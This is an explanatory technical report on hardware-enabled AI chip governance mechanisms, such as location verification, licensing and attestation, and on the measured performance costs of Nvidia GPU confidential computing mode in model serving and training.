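# Performance, silicon and cost overheads of on-chip AI governance mechanisms

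## What on-chip governance mechanisms are and what kinds of cost they carry

On-chip governance mechanisms are features in an AI chip, its firmware or its package that let an outside party verify or limit the chip's location or use. Firmware is the low-level software that the manufacturer supplies for the chip. The AI chips are mostly graphics processing units (GPUs), and Nvidia is the main supplier. The term "on-chip governance mechanisms" comes from *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), a report by the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a think tank in Washington. Many later writers prefer "hardware-enabled mechanisms". The idea is older than AI chips. A security circuit in the iPhone blocks unauthorised apps, and Google uses similar hardware to check remotely that nobody has compromised the chips in its data centres.

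Much of the interest in on-chip governance mechanisms comes from export control. The United States restricts sales of advanced AI chips to China, but exporters and officials have no reliable way to find out who holds a chip once it leaves the country (CNAS, *Technology to Secure the AI Chip Supply Chain*, 2024). The Chip Security Act, introduced in Congress in May 2025, would require a way to track where exported chips are. In mid-November 2026 it was still one of three chip-security bills that might go into the Senate's annual defence act, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Others want these mechanisms for treaties on AI development, under which states would have to check on each other. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for such agreements. Four include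 verification by the chip, four include kill-switches, and three include firmware-enforced licences.

The cost of these features is less settled than their function. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) lists cost, operational impact and lead time as open challenges for every mechanism it covers.

### The main mechanisms

Location verification bounds a chip's distance from servers at known locations, called "landmarks", by timing the chip's signed replies. A landmark sends the chip a random number, which the chip signs with a secret key and returns. If the reply arrives 10 milliseconds after the number was sent, the chip is at most 1,500 kilometres away, because no signal travels faster than light, which covers about 3,000 kilometres in that time, and the signal has to go out and back. Real networks are slower than light,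 so the bound is loose, but a well-placed landmark can still show that a chip is not in China.

Licensing makes a chip's operation depend on a permit that runs out. In what CNAS calls offline licensing, computing uses up the licence, and the chip slows down or turns off once it has done the authorised amount of work. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) describes a scheme from the research organisation RAND in which a GPU with an expired licence would drop to 1% of its normal performance. An off-switch stops the chip altogether. Ansari describes one design, by James Petrie, that spreads thousands of small security blocks over the chip, each able to stop the piece of logic it controls. The Chip Security Act does not require an off-switch, and CAIS Action Fund's campaign page supporting the bill, *The Chip Security Act*, quotes a clause saying that it should not be read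 as requiring a kill switch.

Compute metering counts the arithmetic a chip performs, usually in floating-point operations, or FLOPs. The EU's AI Act already attaches extra duties to general-purpose models trained with more than 10^25 FLOPs, but developers supply the figure, and no independent technical mechanism checks it.

An attested workload report would let a developer prove facts about a particular job. Attestation is a signed report from a chip that proves its identity and the software it has loaded. It is usually paired with a trusted execution environment (TEE), a hardware-isolated area whose contents the machine's operator cannot read or alter. With both, a developer might show a regulator that a training run stayed under a threshold, or left out a prohibited dataset, without revealing the model or the data.

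The most ambitious proposal is the guarantee processor, an auxiliary processor that monitors an accelerator's data and instructions and enforces agreed rules. It would sit with the accelerator in a secure enclosure, a casing that reveals or responds to tampering. In principle it could also do what the other mechanisms do: count operations, check licences, answer location pings and sign reports. Another family of proposals would cap a chip's fast communication with chips outside an approved group, so that nobody could assemble a cluster big enough to train a frontier model.

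### What ships and what exists only on paper

Chips on sale today already contain parts of many of these mechanisms. Nvidia burns a private signing key into each Blackwell GPU at the factory and runs a service that checks the resulting attestation reports, according to its *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won’t Slow You Down*. The same chips offer a trusted execution environment (TEE) that can cover up to eight GPUs. Nvidia's *Confidential AI Solutions* describes a newer system, the Vera Rubin NVL72, whose TEE covers a rack of 72 GPUs and 36 CPUs. Ansari's April 2026 survey is therefore out of date in treating the lack of multi-GPU support as the central limitation of TEEs.

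Some of the hardware needed for metering also exists already. Nvidia's H100, from the generation before Blackwell, has counters for FLOPs, instructions, memory accesses, link traffic and power. Engineers put them there for debugging, and firmware interfaces give access to them, so Ansari considers them the cheapest way to implement metering and the weakest against an owner who wants to cheat.

Location reporting exists in a voluntary form. Nvidia sells a monitoring service, Fleet Intelligence, in which a small program on the server streams data about the GPUs and checks their attestation. TechSpot reports that the service's dashboard shows where the GPUs physically are. But the customer installs and manages the program, so a smuggler would presumably not install it.

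The rest are only proposals: licences that a determined owner could not bypass, off-switches, tamper-resistant meters and guarantee processors. Sources disagree on whether location pings belong on this list. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (2026) states that neither location verification nor offline licensing exists on current hardware, and that nobody can add them to a chip that lacks suitable firmware. Petrie, a former firmware engineer at Intel, thinks adding location verification would be a small job. According to AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?*, the chips already have the communication hardware, so Nvidia would only need to issue a firmware update. Both views can be right if recent GPUs can take the update and many older ones cannot.

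Industry has given conflicting answers on whether the bill's tracking mandates are feasible. In March 2026, the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called them "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Newsroom America reports that Bill Foster, a congressman who co-sponsors the bill, remembers Nvidia's representatives saying "yeah, of course we can do this", though they put nothing in writing.

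### Inside an AI server

A chip's die is the piece of silicon that carries its circuits. Stacks of high-bandwidth memory sit beside the GPU die in the same package and hold the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts. A separate general-purpose processor, the CPU, has its own memory and sends the GPU commands over a link called PCIe. A typical AI server holds eight GPUs, which exchange data over NVLink, Nvidia's fast link. An ordinary data-centre network connects the servers.

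Security features tend to act at the borders between these parts, so their overhead depends on where data travels. Verma and Drean (2026), in *How does NVIDIA Confidential Computing impact inference and training performance?*, summarize their findings as a rule of thumb: with the GPU's security mode on, arithmetic inside the GPU adds no overhead, but every crossing of a protected link does.

AI servers do two kinds of work, training and inference. Training produces the model. In each step, the model makes predictions on a batch of data (the forward pass), the system traces the errors back through the layers, which takes about twice as much arithmetic as the forward pass, and a small update changes the weights. A run can take millions of these steps, and GPUs that share a model must keep combining their partial results. Inference uses the finished model in two phases. During prefill, the GPU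 processes the whole prompt at once, in parallel. During decode, it produces the answer one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Decode involves many short rounds of work with a little communication around each, so a fixed delay per round can slow it badly, while a training step with plenty of arithmetic hides the same delay better.

### Six kinds of cost

In this literature, "overhead" can mean slower computing, a larger chip or a government office staffed with inspectors. The table separates six kinds of overhead by what makes each one grow.

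| Kind of cost | What it consists of | What it grows with | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lost performance | Less work per second with the feature on | Hours of use | Measurements for one feature, GPU confidential computing |
| Die area | Silicon that the added circuits occupy | Chips made | Estimates |
| Power | Electricity for added circuits, or for a longer job | Hours of use | Measurements for GPU confidential computing, estimates otherwise |
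| Bill of materials | Added parts in each unit, such as a second processor or a casing | Units made | Estimates |
| One-off engineering | Design, testing, masks and certification | Number of designs | Estimates |
| Continuing operation | Landmark servers, licence issuing, updates, inspections | Years and size of the fleet | Estimates |

Die area and bill of materials are separate kinds of cost, though both raise the price of each unit. A licence checker on the GPU die takes up silicon that could have been used for arithmetic, and every buyer pays for it, including those who never switch it on. Putting the same checker on a separate chip leaves the GPU die unchanged but adds a part to the bill of materials.

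Designers can also trade one kind of overhead for another. A location check in firmware adds no silicon, so its costs are mostly for engineering and operation. Encryption in software needs no new circuits but slows every transfer, and a dedicated encryption circuit removes some of that delay but takes up chip area.

A GPU can draw less power and still use more energy for each token it generates. Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, served a small language model to 64 simultaneous requests with confidential computing off and then on, using serving software that had not been adapted to confidential computing. Turning it on reduced the GPU's power draw from 687 to 543 watts, because the GPU spent more time idle. Throughput fell proportionally more, from 11,137 to 6,805 tokens per second, so each token took about 29% more energy.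 With a different model and a setup that lost under 2% of its throughput, energy per token hardly changed.

The table counts a cost as measured if somebody found it by running the same work on real hardware with and without the feature. All other figures are estimates of varying quality. CNAS estimated that leading firms would need 18 months to four years to harden existing chip security. Petrie calculated from transistor counts that 10,000 security blocks would take less than 1% of an H100's die. IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips* estimated that a software-based location system would cost under $1 million to set up and run for several years, a figure that combines engineering and operating costs. CSET's *Tracking AI Chips*, a September 2026 study from Georgetown University, uses the less specific phrase "feasible but non-trivial". Some costs have not been estimated at all. A guarantee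 processor would handle all the traffic in and out of the accelerator, and Ansari notes that the published literature has not addressed how much that would slow the chip down.

### Why most measurements come from confidential computing

Confidential computing mode, or CC mode, extends a TEE to an Nvidia GPU by encrypting its links and protecting its memory from the host. Nvidia built it for companies that run sensitive work on machines they do not control, rather than for governance, but it supplies the attestation and isolation that many governance proposals build on. Anyone with a suitable server can turn it on and off, so its effect can be measured in a controlled experiment. Asad and Grunseid ran every test in pairs on one machine, with the same disks and GPUs, and changed only the GPU's CC setting and the matching protection on the CPU side.

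Asad and Grunseid found that well-configured serving lost about 1 to 3% of its throughput, while Verma and Drean measured losses of 18 to 32% in training. The slowdown comes from outside the GPU's arithmetic. Yin and Wang (2026), in *The Serialized Bridge*, found that matrix multiplication, the main operation in AI, ran at 99.8% of its normal speed on a GPU that still lost 13 to 27% of its throughput when serving a model. These researchers' employers all have a business in confidential computing, as does Nvidia, whose own tests showed serving losses of 1.0 to 7.5%. All these firms have a reason to report low losses, which makes the high figures more credible.

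These figures are surely too high for some governance mechanisms. Nvidia describes attestation as typically a single exchange at start-up that adds no delay to individual requests, and a location ping is an occasional short message. Neither requires the owner to encrypt all traffic between CPU and GPU. The figures probably apply best to the proposal that O'Gara and colleagues discuss for verifying how a cluster is wired, which might work by encrypting the connections between chips. Blackwell GPUs in CC mode already do that over NVLink.

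The figures for CC mode omit some costs of other mechanisms, because CC mode does not count operations against a quota, check a licence or pass traffic through a second processor. CNAS warns that commercial security of this type is not usually designed to stop a well-resourced attacker who has possession of the hardware. Export-control agencies worry about that kind of attacker. The experiments are also small. Asad and Grunseid tested a single eight-GPU server, while frontier developers train on clusters that can exceed 100,000 GPUs. They did not measure traffic between servers or the time taken by attestation and start-up.

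### Converting between slowdown, throughput loss and extra chips

Published results come in units that look alike and are not. Suppose a training step takes *r* times as long with a feature on as with it off. The machine then does 1/*r* of its former work per second, so the throughput loss is

*x* = 1 − 1/*r*.

To get the old output back, the owner needs 1/(1 − *x*) = *r* times as many chips. The percentage of extra chips is therefore the same as the percentage of extra time, and both are larger than the percentage of throughput lost.

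| Step time, relative to normal | Throughput loss | Extra chips for the same output |
|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 1.0% | 1% |
| 1.031 | 3% | 3.1% |
| 1.13 | 11.5% | 13% |
| 1.25 | 20% | 25% |
| 1.43 | 30% | 43% |
| 2.00 | 50% | 100% |

Replacing lost throughput takes a larger percentage of extra chips than the percentage of throughput lost, and the difference is negligible for small losses but grows with the loss. An owner of 10,000 chips who loses 3% of throughput must add about 310 chips (3.1%) to make up for it. At a loss of 30%, the owner must add nearly 4,300 (about 43%).

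In Asad and Grunseid's training results, one step took 13.95 seconds normally and 15.8 seconds in CC mode, which they label a 13% "tax". The 13% measures extra time, or the extra chips needed to make up for it. It is equivalent to a throughput loss of 11.5%, which is the figure to compare with Verma and Drean's training results, since those are throughput losses. Serving results reported as delays need the same conversion. If the wait between tokens grows by 30%, throughput falls by roughly 23%, and if the wait doubles, throughput halves.

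The formula for extra chips assumes that each added chip does as much useful work as the existing ones. That is about right for serving, where a company can run more copies of a model side by side. A training run on more GPUs usually spends more of its time on communication, so it would need somewhat more extra chips than the formula gives.

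## Where GPU confidential computing loses time

Confidential computing (CC) mode slows a server mainly where data or commands cross a protected link. When the server runs a language model, each decode step can require nearly 200 of these crossings.

### What CC mode encrypts

In CC mode, a customer's software runs in a confidential virtual machine, which forms the CPU's part of the TEE. The experiments described below used Intel's TDX technology to protect this machine. According to *NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified* (Gu, Stephen and colleagues, 2025), the CPU's memory controller encrypts whatever the virtual machine writes to main memory, using a key unique to that machine.

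The next boundary is the PCIe link between CPU and GPU. Anyone with access to the server could attach an analyser to this link, so both ends encrypt all data and commands that cross it with AES-GCM, a standard cipher that also detects tampering. The GPU System Processor, a small control processor on the GPU, exchanges encrypted messages with the driver in the virtual machine.

The last boundary is between GPUs. Blackwell GPUs encrypt the data they send over NVLink. Hopper GPUs, the previous generation, do not, so a single customer gets all eight GPUs in a Hopper server (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025, *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs*).

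CC mode blocks outside access to protected GPU memory but does not encrypt it. Gu and colleagues, who studied the H100 at IBM and Ohio State University, report that a firewall protects a region that can cover about 90% of GPU memory, and that the contents are unencrypted. The white paper by Nertney and Mandakolathur, who work at Nvidia, is less explicit, but it describes the GPU decrypting data on its way into protected memory and processing it there. Asad and Grunseid write that CC mode also encrypts GPU memory, which is incorrect.

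Leaving this memory unencrypted is safe only if attackers cannot tap the wiring between the GPU die and its memory stacks. The wiring is so fine that tapping it is unlikely to work, according to *Dissecting Performance Overheads of Confidential Computing on GPU-based Systems* (Yang, Sonji and Jog, 2025). That assumption may be reasonable for a cloud customer, but it is less so against the well-resourced owners that CNAS warns about. A governance mechanism designed to resist them might have to encrypt GPU memory as well, and none of the measurements below include that overhead.

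### Why arithmetic is almost free

Once data has reached the GPU's memory, the GPU can process it at close to its normal speed. Yin and Wang ran 96,000 matrix multiplications in a row on a B300, a Blackwell GPU, without any contact with the CPU. The run took 7,029 milliseconds with CC mode off and 7,038 with it on, a difference of 0.12%, in line with the 99.8% of normal speed in their simpler test. Yang and colleagues, at the University of Virginia, ran a varied set of programs on an H100 and found that kernels (functions that run on the GPU) took 0.48% longer on average with CC mode on.

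In Yin and Wang's memory test, the B300's throughput fell from 3,156 to 2,879 gigabytes per second, about 9%. They call this a modest drop and treat GPU memory as unaffected. They may be right, since the long chain of multiplications also read its data from GPU memory and hardly slowed. However, each result comes from a single run.

CC mode takes up little memory. Asad and Grunseid found that it reserves 700 megabytes of a B200's 183 gigabytes, whatever the workload.

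Computation on the GPU loses little time in CC mode unless a kernel has to fetch data from the CPU while it runs. Some programs use "unified memory", in which the system moves blocks of data to the GPU when the GPU needs them. CC mode encrypts and decrypts every block on the way, and Yang and colleagues found that kernels using unified memory slowed by a factor of 189 on average.

### The bounce buffer

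A GPU can normally read the CPU's memory directly, but in CC mode the virtual machine's memory is closed to every device. Data has to pass through a bounce buffer, a region of host memory that both the CPU and GPU can access and that holds only encrypted data. In Yang and colleagues' breakdown of a copy to the GPU, software prepares the data in the virtual machine's private memory, encrypts it on the CPU and copies the result into the bounce buffer. The GPU then fetches the data, decrypts it and stores it in its own memory. Data going back to the CPU follows the same path in reverse.

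Confidential computing makes large copies roughly five times slower. On Yin and Wang's B300, copy speed to the GPU fell from 55.5 to 11.3 gigabytes per second. On their H200, a Hopper GPU, it fell to 10.0, so the limit predates Blackwell. Asad and Grunseid measured just under 10 gigabytes per second for large copies on a B200.

Encryption on the CPU explains part of the limit on copy speed. Asad and Grunseid found that each GPU's secure session runs on a single CPU core. One core of their server could encrypt at most 13.9 gigabytes per second, and copies reached about 72% of that. Using 16 threads cut the speed of copying to the GPU from 10.2 to 5.4 gigabytes per second. Copy speed also depends on the CPU model. Yang and colleagues used an older server processor that could encrypt only 3.4 gigabytes per second on one core, and their copies reached 3.0.

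A faster cipher would not solve the whole problem, though. When Yin and Wang disabled the CPU's special instructions for AES, two-way copying speed fell from 40.4 to 5.5 gigabytes per second, which confirms that encryption on the CPU is part of the path. Disabling only the widest and fastest of those instructions reduced it by 3.4%. They conclude that the limit comes mainly from the small number of secure copy channels the GPU provides. A program can get more of this capacity by opening several contexts (separate sessions with the GPU) in CUDA, Nvidia's programming platform. On another Blackwell card, 24 contexts raised the total speed from about 5 to 35 gigabytes per second. Asad and Grunseid used only one context, so the two results are compatible.

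Programmers usually "pin" memory they want to copy quickly, which fixes it in place so that the GPU can fetch it directly. In Verma and Drean's tests, however, CC mode made pinned memory slower to copy than ordinary memory. Copy speeds fell from 55.7 gigabytes per second to between 4 and 11 for pinned memory, and from 19.2 to 15.0 for ordinary memory. They suspect that Nvidia has not optimised pinned memory for CC mode, but only Nvidia could confirm that.

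Copying speed matters most when a server loads a model. Yin and Wang needed 287 seconds to load a 120-billion-parameter model with standard software in CC mode, and 8.4 seconds after they spread the work over a pool of contexts opened beforehand. Once the model is in GPU memory, decode moves only a few kilobytes per token, so the limit on large copies hardly affects it.

### Small copies that hold up the next step

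At the end of each decode step, the GPU sends the selected token to the CPU in a tiny copy. Normally the serving software prepares the next step while the copy finishes in the background. In CC mode, requesting the copy can block the software until the data has come through the bounce buffer. The software cannot launch the next step while it waits, so the GPU runs out of work.

Yin and Wang tested whether small copies could still overlap with CC mode on. They sent 32-byte copies from a B300 to the CPU through one stream and then through 16 (a stream is a queue of GPU work that can normally run alongside others). Using 16 streams cut the average time per copy from 17 to 13 microseconds with CC mode off, but only from 40 to 39 microseconds with it on, so in CC mode the copies were in effect running one after another. The H200 showed the same pattern.

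On the B300, this turns a useful optimisation into a harmful one. vLLM, a widely used open-source serving program, normally overlaps the copying of one step's results with preparation for the next. The overlap saved about 3 milliseconds per step with CC mode off and added about 4 with it on. On the H200 in CC mode, it made almost no difference. Yin and Wang think the slowdown is worse on a faster GPU because everything speeds up except the crossing.

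Exactly why some small copies become so slow is still unclear. In one of Yin and Wang's serving tests, 1,138 small copies accounted for nearly all the lost time, averaging 1,389 microseconds each, against 32 normally. Yin and Wang attribute this to a fixed cost of about 330 microseconds per crossing, which is hard to reconcile with other evidence. Asad and Grunseid measured a setup time of only 3 to 6 microseconds for small copies. In Yin and Wang's own profile, copies into memory that the software had already set aside took just 6 microseconds longer than normal. Setting memory aside for the slow copies did not fix the problem, but rescheduling the transfers did. The slow copies therefore probably spent most of their time waiting behind other transfers.

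The best-tested fix is to move the blocking copy to a separate worker thread. The copy takes as long as before, but the main thread can keep launching work. Asad and Grunseid applied this and some related patches to SGLang, another open-source serving program, on a single GPU. The time per output token fell from 8.68 to 5.63 milliseconds, matching the time with CC mode off. Yin and Wang wrote a similar patch for vLLM in about 30 lines. They also found that a cruder fix, a setting that turns the overlap off, recovered 57% of the lost time in their main test.

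### The cost of a launch

Almost everything the GPU does starts with a kernel launch, a command from the CPU to run one kernel. On Asad and Grunseid's B200, turning CC mode on raised the time for a launch from 3.45 to 15.7 microseconds. Waiting for the GPU to report that it had finished took 1.6 to 1.7 microseconds with CC mode on or off.

Twelve microseconds matter because one decode step can involve many launches. As a simple model, Asad and Grunseid propose

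added time per step = number of launches × 12 microseconds.

The formula was applied to vLLM serving a 9-billion-parameter model on one B200, with eight requests at a time. Throughput was 1,772 tokens per second with CC mode off. Each step produces eight tokens, so a step took 8/1,772 of a second, or 4.51 milliseconds. With CC mode on, throughput fell to 1,179 tokens per second and a step took 6.79 milliseconds, about 2.3 milliseconds longer. The formula gives an increase of about 2.2 milliseconds for 185 launches at 12 microseconds each.

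The match is weak evidence for the formula, because Asad and Grunseid worked out the 185 launches by dividing the measured delay by the extra time per launch. Their synthetic program that imitates decode is a better test, because they knew each step had about 181 launches. The formula predicts an extra 2.2 milliseconds per step, but CC mode added 3.7, or about 20 microseconds per launch. Asad and Grunseid advise treating 12 microseconds as a minimum.

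Launches take even longer when several GPUs work together. Asad and Grunseid measured about 31 microseconds per launch with eight B200s in one confidential group. Verma and Drean found that adding a second GPU doubles the overhead on Blackwell but causes no similar jump on Hopper, and they could not explain the difference.

Encryption itself takes up little of this time. In the vLLM test it used 0.5% of the CPU's time, and Verma and Drean also found that most of the delay came from setup before the encryption. On an H100, Yang and colleagues found that launches took 1.42 times as long on average in CC mode and went through about 52 nested function calls instead of 37. Some of the added calls set up a bounce buffer and switched memory from private to shared, which requires the virtual machine to call software outside itself. Asad and Grunseid blame the slower launches on the encrypted channel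 to the GPU System Processor. But Gu and colleagues found that this processor communicates only with the lowest level of the driver, and that a second secure processor also serves CUDA programs, so the exact route of a launch command is uncertain.

### Recording launches in a CUDA graph

A CUDA graph is a recorded sequence of kernel launches that the CPU replays with a single command. Since CC mode charges for each command, replaying a graph avoids most of the charge. Asad and Grunseid ran their synthetic program both ways:

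| How the program launches kernels | Step time, CC off | Step time, CC on | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| One at a time | 2,644 µs | 6,358 µs | 2.41 |
| All in one graph | 2,500 µs | 2,589 µs | 1.04 |

With CC mode off, the graph made the program about 5% faster. With it on, the graph cut the step time by 59%.

Real serving software gets less of this benefit. vLLM splits its graph at every attention layer (the part of the model that relates each token to earlier ones), so Asad and Grunseid think that about 185 launches per step remain. Graphs still help a good deal. When Verma and Drean turned them off in vLLM, the decode overhead rose by a further 25 to 35 percentage points. But when Yin and Wang recorded everything in one graph in vLLM, it ran slightly slower than the split version. Yang and colleagues found a related problem when they merged kernels. The first launch of a new kernel is much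 slower than later ones, so merging everything into a single kernel left only slow first launches.

Sources disagree about how much launches matter. Nvidia says inference slows down because of launch delay and slower copying, and that launch delay is often the larger cause. Yin and Wang reject launches as an explanation for their results and blame the small copies. The disagreement probably comes mostly from differences in the number of simultaneous requests. A CPU can issue the next launches while the GPU is still busy, so the delay disappears if each kernel runs long enough, as Yang and colleagues showed. Yin and Wang served 128 requests at once, which gives each kernel far more to do than Asad and Grunseid's eight. The delay in Yin and Wang's test was 8.7 milliseconds per token, and 185 launches at 12 microseconds each would explain only a quarter of that even if none of the launch time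 overlapped with other work. With the overlapping copies turned off, CC mode added only 0.36 milliseconds.

### Traffic between GPUs

GPUs that share a model combine their partial results through exchanges called collective communication. NVLink remains fast in CC mode. Yin and Wang measured 510 gigabytes per second between two B300s, about 45 times the speed of a copy from the CPU.

Asad and Grunseid reported that encrypting NVLink on four B200s reduced bandwidth by 10 to 18%. Transfers by the GPU's dedicated copying hardware lost 11 to 12%, and transfers by its computing cores lost 18%. Their 10% estimate for collective operations looks too low. Their reported speed for an all-reduce, in which every GPU ends up with the sum of all the partial results, fell from 185 to 156 gigabytes per second, a loss of 16%. The loss for an all-to-all exchange works out at 13%.

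Small messages slow down more. The delay for a short write from one GPU to another rose from 3.7 to 14.5 microseconds. A link running at 510 gigabytes per second could carry 5.5 megabytes in the extra 10.8 microseconds, so the fixed delay accounts for almost all the transfer time of a message of a few kilobytes. Tensor parallelism, which splits each layer of a model across GPUs, repeats this delay because it typically needs two exchanges per layer. At 10 to 15 microseconds per exchange, a 60-layer model would lose 1.2 to 1.8 milliseconds on every token.

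It would be natural to blame encryption for this delay, but Hopper has almost the same delay and sends its NVLink traffic unencrypted. Verma and Drean measured both generations:

| Measurement in CC mode | Hopper (H200) | Blackwell (B300) |
|---|---|---|
| NVLink traffic | Unencrypted | Encrypted |
| Extra delay per small exchange between GPUs | 9–13 µs | 10–15 µs |
| NVLink bandwidth kept for large transfers | 94% | 89% |
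| Time to issue a launch, relative to normal | About 2.0 times | 3.5 times |
| Pinned-memory copying speed kept | About 18% | About 20% |
| Arithmetic inside the NVLink switch | Available | Disabled |

Researchers attribute the delay to work that Nvidia's secure firmware does before each exchange, whatever its size. The firmware is closed, so nobody outside Nvidia can see what that work is. Encryption may account for some of the lost bandwidth, but Hopper loses 6% of its bandwidth even without encryption.

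This matters for the wiring checks that O'Gara and colleagues discuss, because a mechanism that encrypted NVLink without the rest of CC mode might avoid most of the fixed delay. That is a guess from the Hopper comparison, since none of these experiments tested encryption on its own.

Blackwell's remaining handicap is the loss of multicast, a feature that lets the NVLink switch do part of the arithmetic. In an all-reduce with multicast, each GPU sends its partial result to the switch once, and the switch adds the results. On Blackwell the switch lies outside the trusted area and handles only encrypted data, which it cannot add. Nvidia therefore disables multicast in CC mode, and the GPUs exchange partial results and do the additions themselves, which uses bandwidth and computing time. Hopper's switches are inside the trusted area and can still do the additions. Some kernels use multicast for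 only a small part of their work but cannot run without it, so Nvidia patched one in SGLang to use ordinary GPU memory instead. None of these studies separately measured the slowdown from losing multicast.

### What software can fix

Much of the slowdown comes from serving software designed for fast kernel launches and copies that never block. Its developers can change this design without modifying the chip. Other delays come from the driver, the firmware or the hardware, and users can only trigger them less often.

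| Cause of delay | Where it lies | What helps now |
|---|---|---|
| Copies that block the next step | Mostly serving software | A worker thread, or no overlapping |
| Too many launches per step | Serving software | CUDA graphs |
| Poor choice of kernels | Serving software | A different clock for timing tests |
| Slow large copies | Driver and secure copy channels | Several contexts |
| Extra time for each launch | Driver and firmware | Fewer launches |
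| Fixed delay per exchange between GPUs | Firmware | Splitting the model across fewer GPUs |
| Lower NVLink bandwidth | Hardware and perhaps firmware | Less traffic between GPUs |
| No arithmetic in the switch | Blackwell's trusted area | Kernels that do not need it |

The poor choice of kernels is a side effect of a security measure. Serving software often measures the speed of several versions of a kernel and keeps the fastest. In CC mode, Nvidia restricts the usual timers because precise timings could reveal something about the data, and the timers can return negative durations. The software then has little reliable timing information to choose with. Nvidia's patch makes the software read a different clock on the GPU.

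Nvidia disables the GPU's performance counters in confidential computing (CC) mode because they can leak information. Ansari considers these counters the lowest-overhead basis for compute metering. A regulator who wanted both counter-based metering and full CC mode would need Nvidia to change how CC mode works. Nertney and Mandakolathur describe a developer mode that keeps the encryption and unblocks the counters, but it reopens the leak.

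Whether a server has these patches can matter more than which GPU it has. Asad and Grunseid reported throughput losses on a single B200 ranging from under 1% to over a third, depending largely on the software. Verma and Drean expect Nvidia to move some of the fixes into its driver, so that application developers no longer need to know about CC mode. They also think Nvidia can fix the launch delay, but they are less hopeful about multicast, because restoring it would mean trusting the switch again.

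### Replacing the bounce buffer

The longer-term remedy for the CPU–GPU link is the TEE Device Interface Security Protocol (TDISP), a standard whose approach is also called TEE-I/O. A virtual machine checks the GPU before admitting it to its trusted area. The GPU can then read the virtual machine's memory directly, and hardware at each end of the link encrypts the traffic. Nertney and Mandakolathur expect this to be faster because it removes the shared buffer and the copying into and out of it.

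TDISP should help copies most. Encryption would no longer depend on one CPU core, pinned memory could be fast again, and small copies might no longer block. TDISP would also let GPUs exchange data directly with network cards, which CC mode currently prevents. Its effect on launches is harder to predict. It should make some of the setup that Yang and colleagues observed unnecessary, but any delay inside the GPU's firmware could remain. It would not affect NVLink, which is a separate link.

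TDISP had not reached the tested systems by mid-2026, so its effect on performance is still a forecast. In August 2025, Nertney and Mandakolathur listed it as an option for Blackwell with compatible CPUs and "supported firmware and driver releases", but also wrote of using it "in the future". In June 2026, Asad and Grunseid wrote that the hardware and driver support it needed was not yet shipping for their system, and Verma and Drean cited the Linux kernel as one place that lacked support.

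Encrypting PCIe traffic without bounce buffers requires a CPU and GPU that both support TDISP, and any PCIe switch between them must be able to pass the encrypted traffic. Nvidia's white paper lists this option only for Blackwell, so Hopper chips already in use would presumably keep their bounce buffers. Nvidia's next generation partly avoids these requirements, since the Vera Rubin NVL72 connects its CPUs and GPUs with a version of NVLink. Nvidia's product page advertises "near-unencrypted performance" but gives no measurements.

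## Measured slowdowns when serving models

Published tests of CC mode report losses ranging from almost nothing to more than half of a server's throughput. Most of this variation comes from differences in software and workload, and some comes from researchers using different units. Percentages in this section are throughput losses unless otherwise stated.

### Early results on Hopper

The first tests used Hopper GPUs and mostly found small losses. Zhu, Yin and colleagues (2024), in *Confidential Computing on NVIDIA Hopper GPUs*, ran three models in vLLM on an H100 and an H200, with CC mode on and off. Several of the researchers worked at Phala, which offers a confidential cloud service. With one request served at a time, the H100 lost 6.9% with an 8-billion-parameter model, 4.6% with a 14-billion-parameter model and nothing measurable with a 70-billion-parameter model. The H200 lost 8.8%,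 6.2% and 2.3%. Zhu and colleagues describe the loss as under 7% for most typical queries. The wait for the first token increased more, by 18 to 26% with the two smaller models.

The small slowdown measured for the 70-billion-parameter model is weak evidence that CC mode has little overhead, because the model ran so slowly. CC mode added about 0.6 milliseconds per token with the smallest model and 0.7 with the middle one. The 70-billion-parameter model, which was compressed to fit on one GPU, produced only 2.5 tokens per second on the H100, or one every 400 milliseconds. An extra 0.7 milliseconds would add less than 0.2% to that time, but it would be a larger share on a faster setup.

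In *Confidential LLM Inference*, Chrapek, Copik and colleagues (2025) found losses of 4.4 to 7.5% with the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2, using a newer version of vLLM on an H100 rented from Microsoft's Azure cloud. The losses shrank as batches and prompts grew. The baseline was an ordinary Azure rental with the same type of GPU, so differences between the two machines may account for part of such a small loss. Chrapek and colleagues work at ETH Zurich. Intel, whose TDX technology they also tested, supplied hardware and some of the funding.

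CC mode slows a server much more when the server keeps switching models. In *Performance of Confidential Computing GPUs*, Martínez Ibarra, Stephen and colleagues at the University of Murcia and IBM Research (2025) had one H100 serve three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, holding only one at a time. Over 20-minute runs, the server handled 45 to 70% more requests with CC mode off, which means that turning it on reduced throughput by 31 to 41%. Nearly all the loss came from slower loading. Once a model was in GPU memory, requests ran at the same rate in both modes. With a 40-second deadline, the server finished 50% of requests on time in CC mode and 70% without it. With an 80-second deadline, it finished over 90% on time in both modes.

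Not all later Hopper tests have confirmed the low figures for steady serving. For *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (2026), Wang, Waqas and Smith of Mozilla's Anonym rented an H100 from Google Cloud and sent it more requests than it could handle. They report gaps of 17.7% for a 7-billion-parameter model and 21.1% for a 30-billion-parameter model, calculated as a share of the speed in CC mode. As a share of normal speed, the losses are 15.0% and 17.5%. The larger model's throughput stopped rising at 32 simultaneous requests in CC mode, compared with about 40 in normal mode. The paper does not name the serving software, which makes the cause of the slowdown hard to trace.

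Schambach, Arnautov and colleagues (2026), in *ENCLAVEX*, found still larger losses on an H200. They served an 8-billion-parameter model with TensorRT-LLM, Nvidia's serving program, using prompts and answers of 128 tokens. They report a throughput "overhead" of 62.8% with one request at a time, falling to 35.0% with 64. The wait between tokens rose by 73.9% with one request and 35.2% with 64. The two figures for 64 requests agree only if "35% overhead" means that the normal server was 35% faster, which is a throughput loss of 26%. Read the same way, the loss for a single request is 39%.

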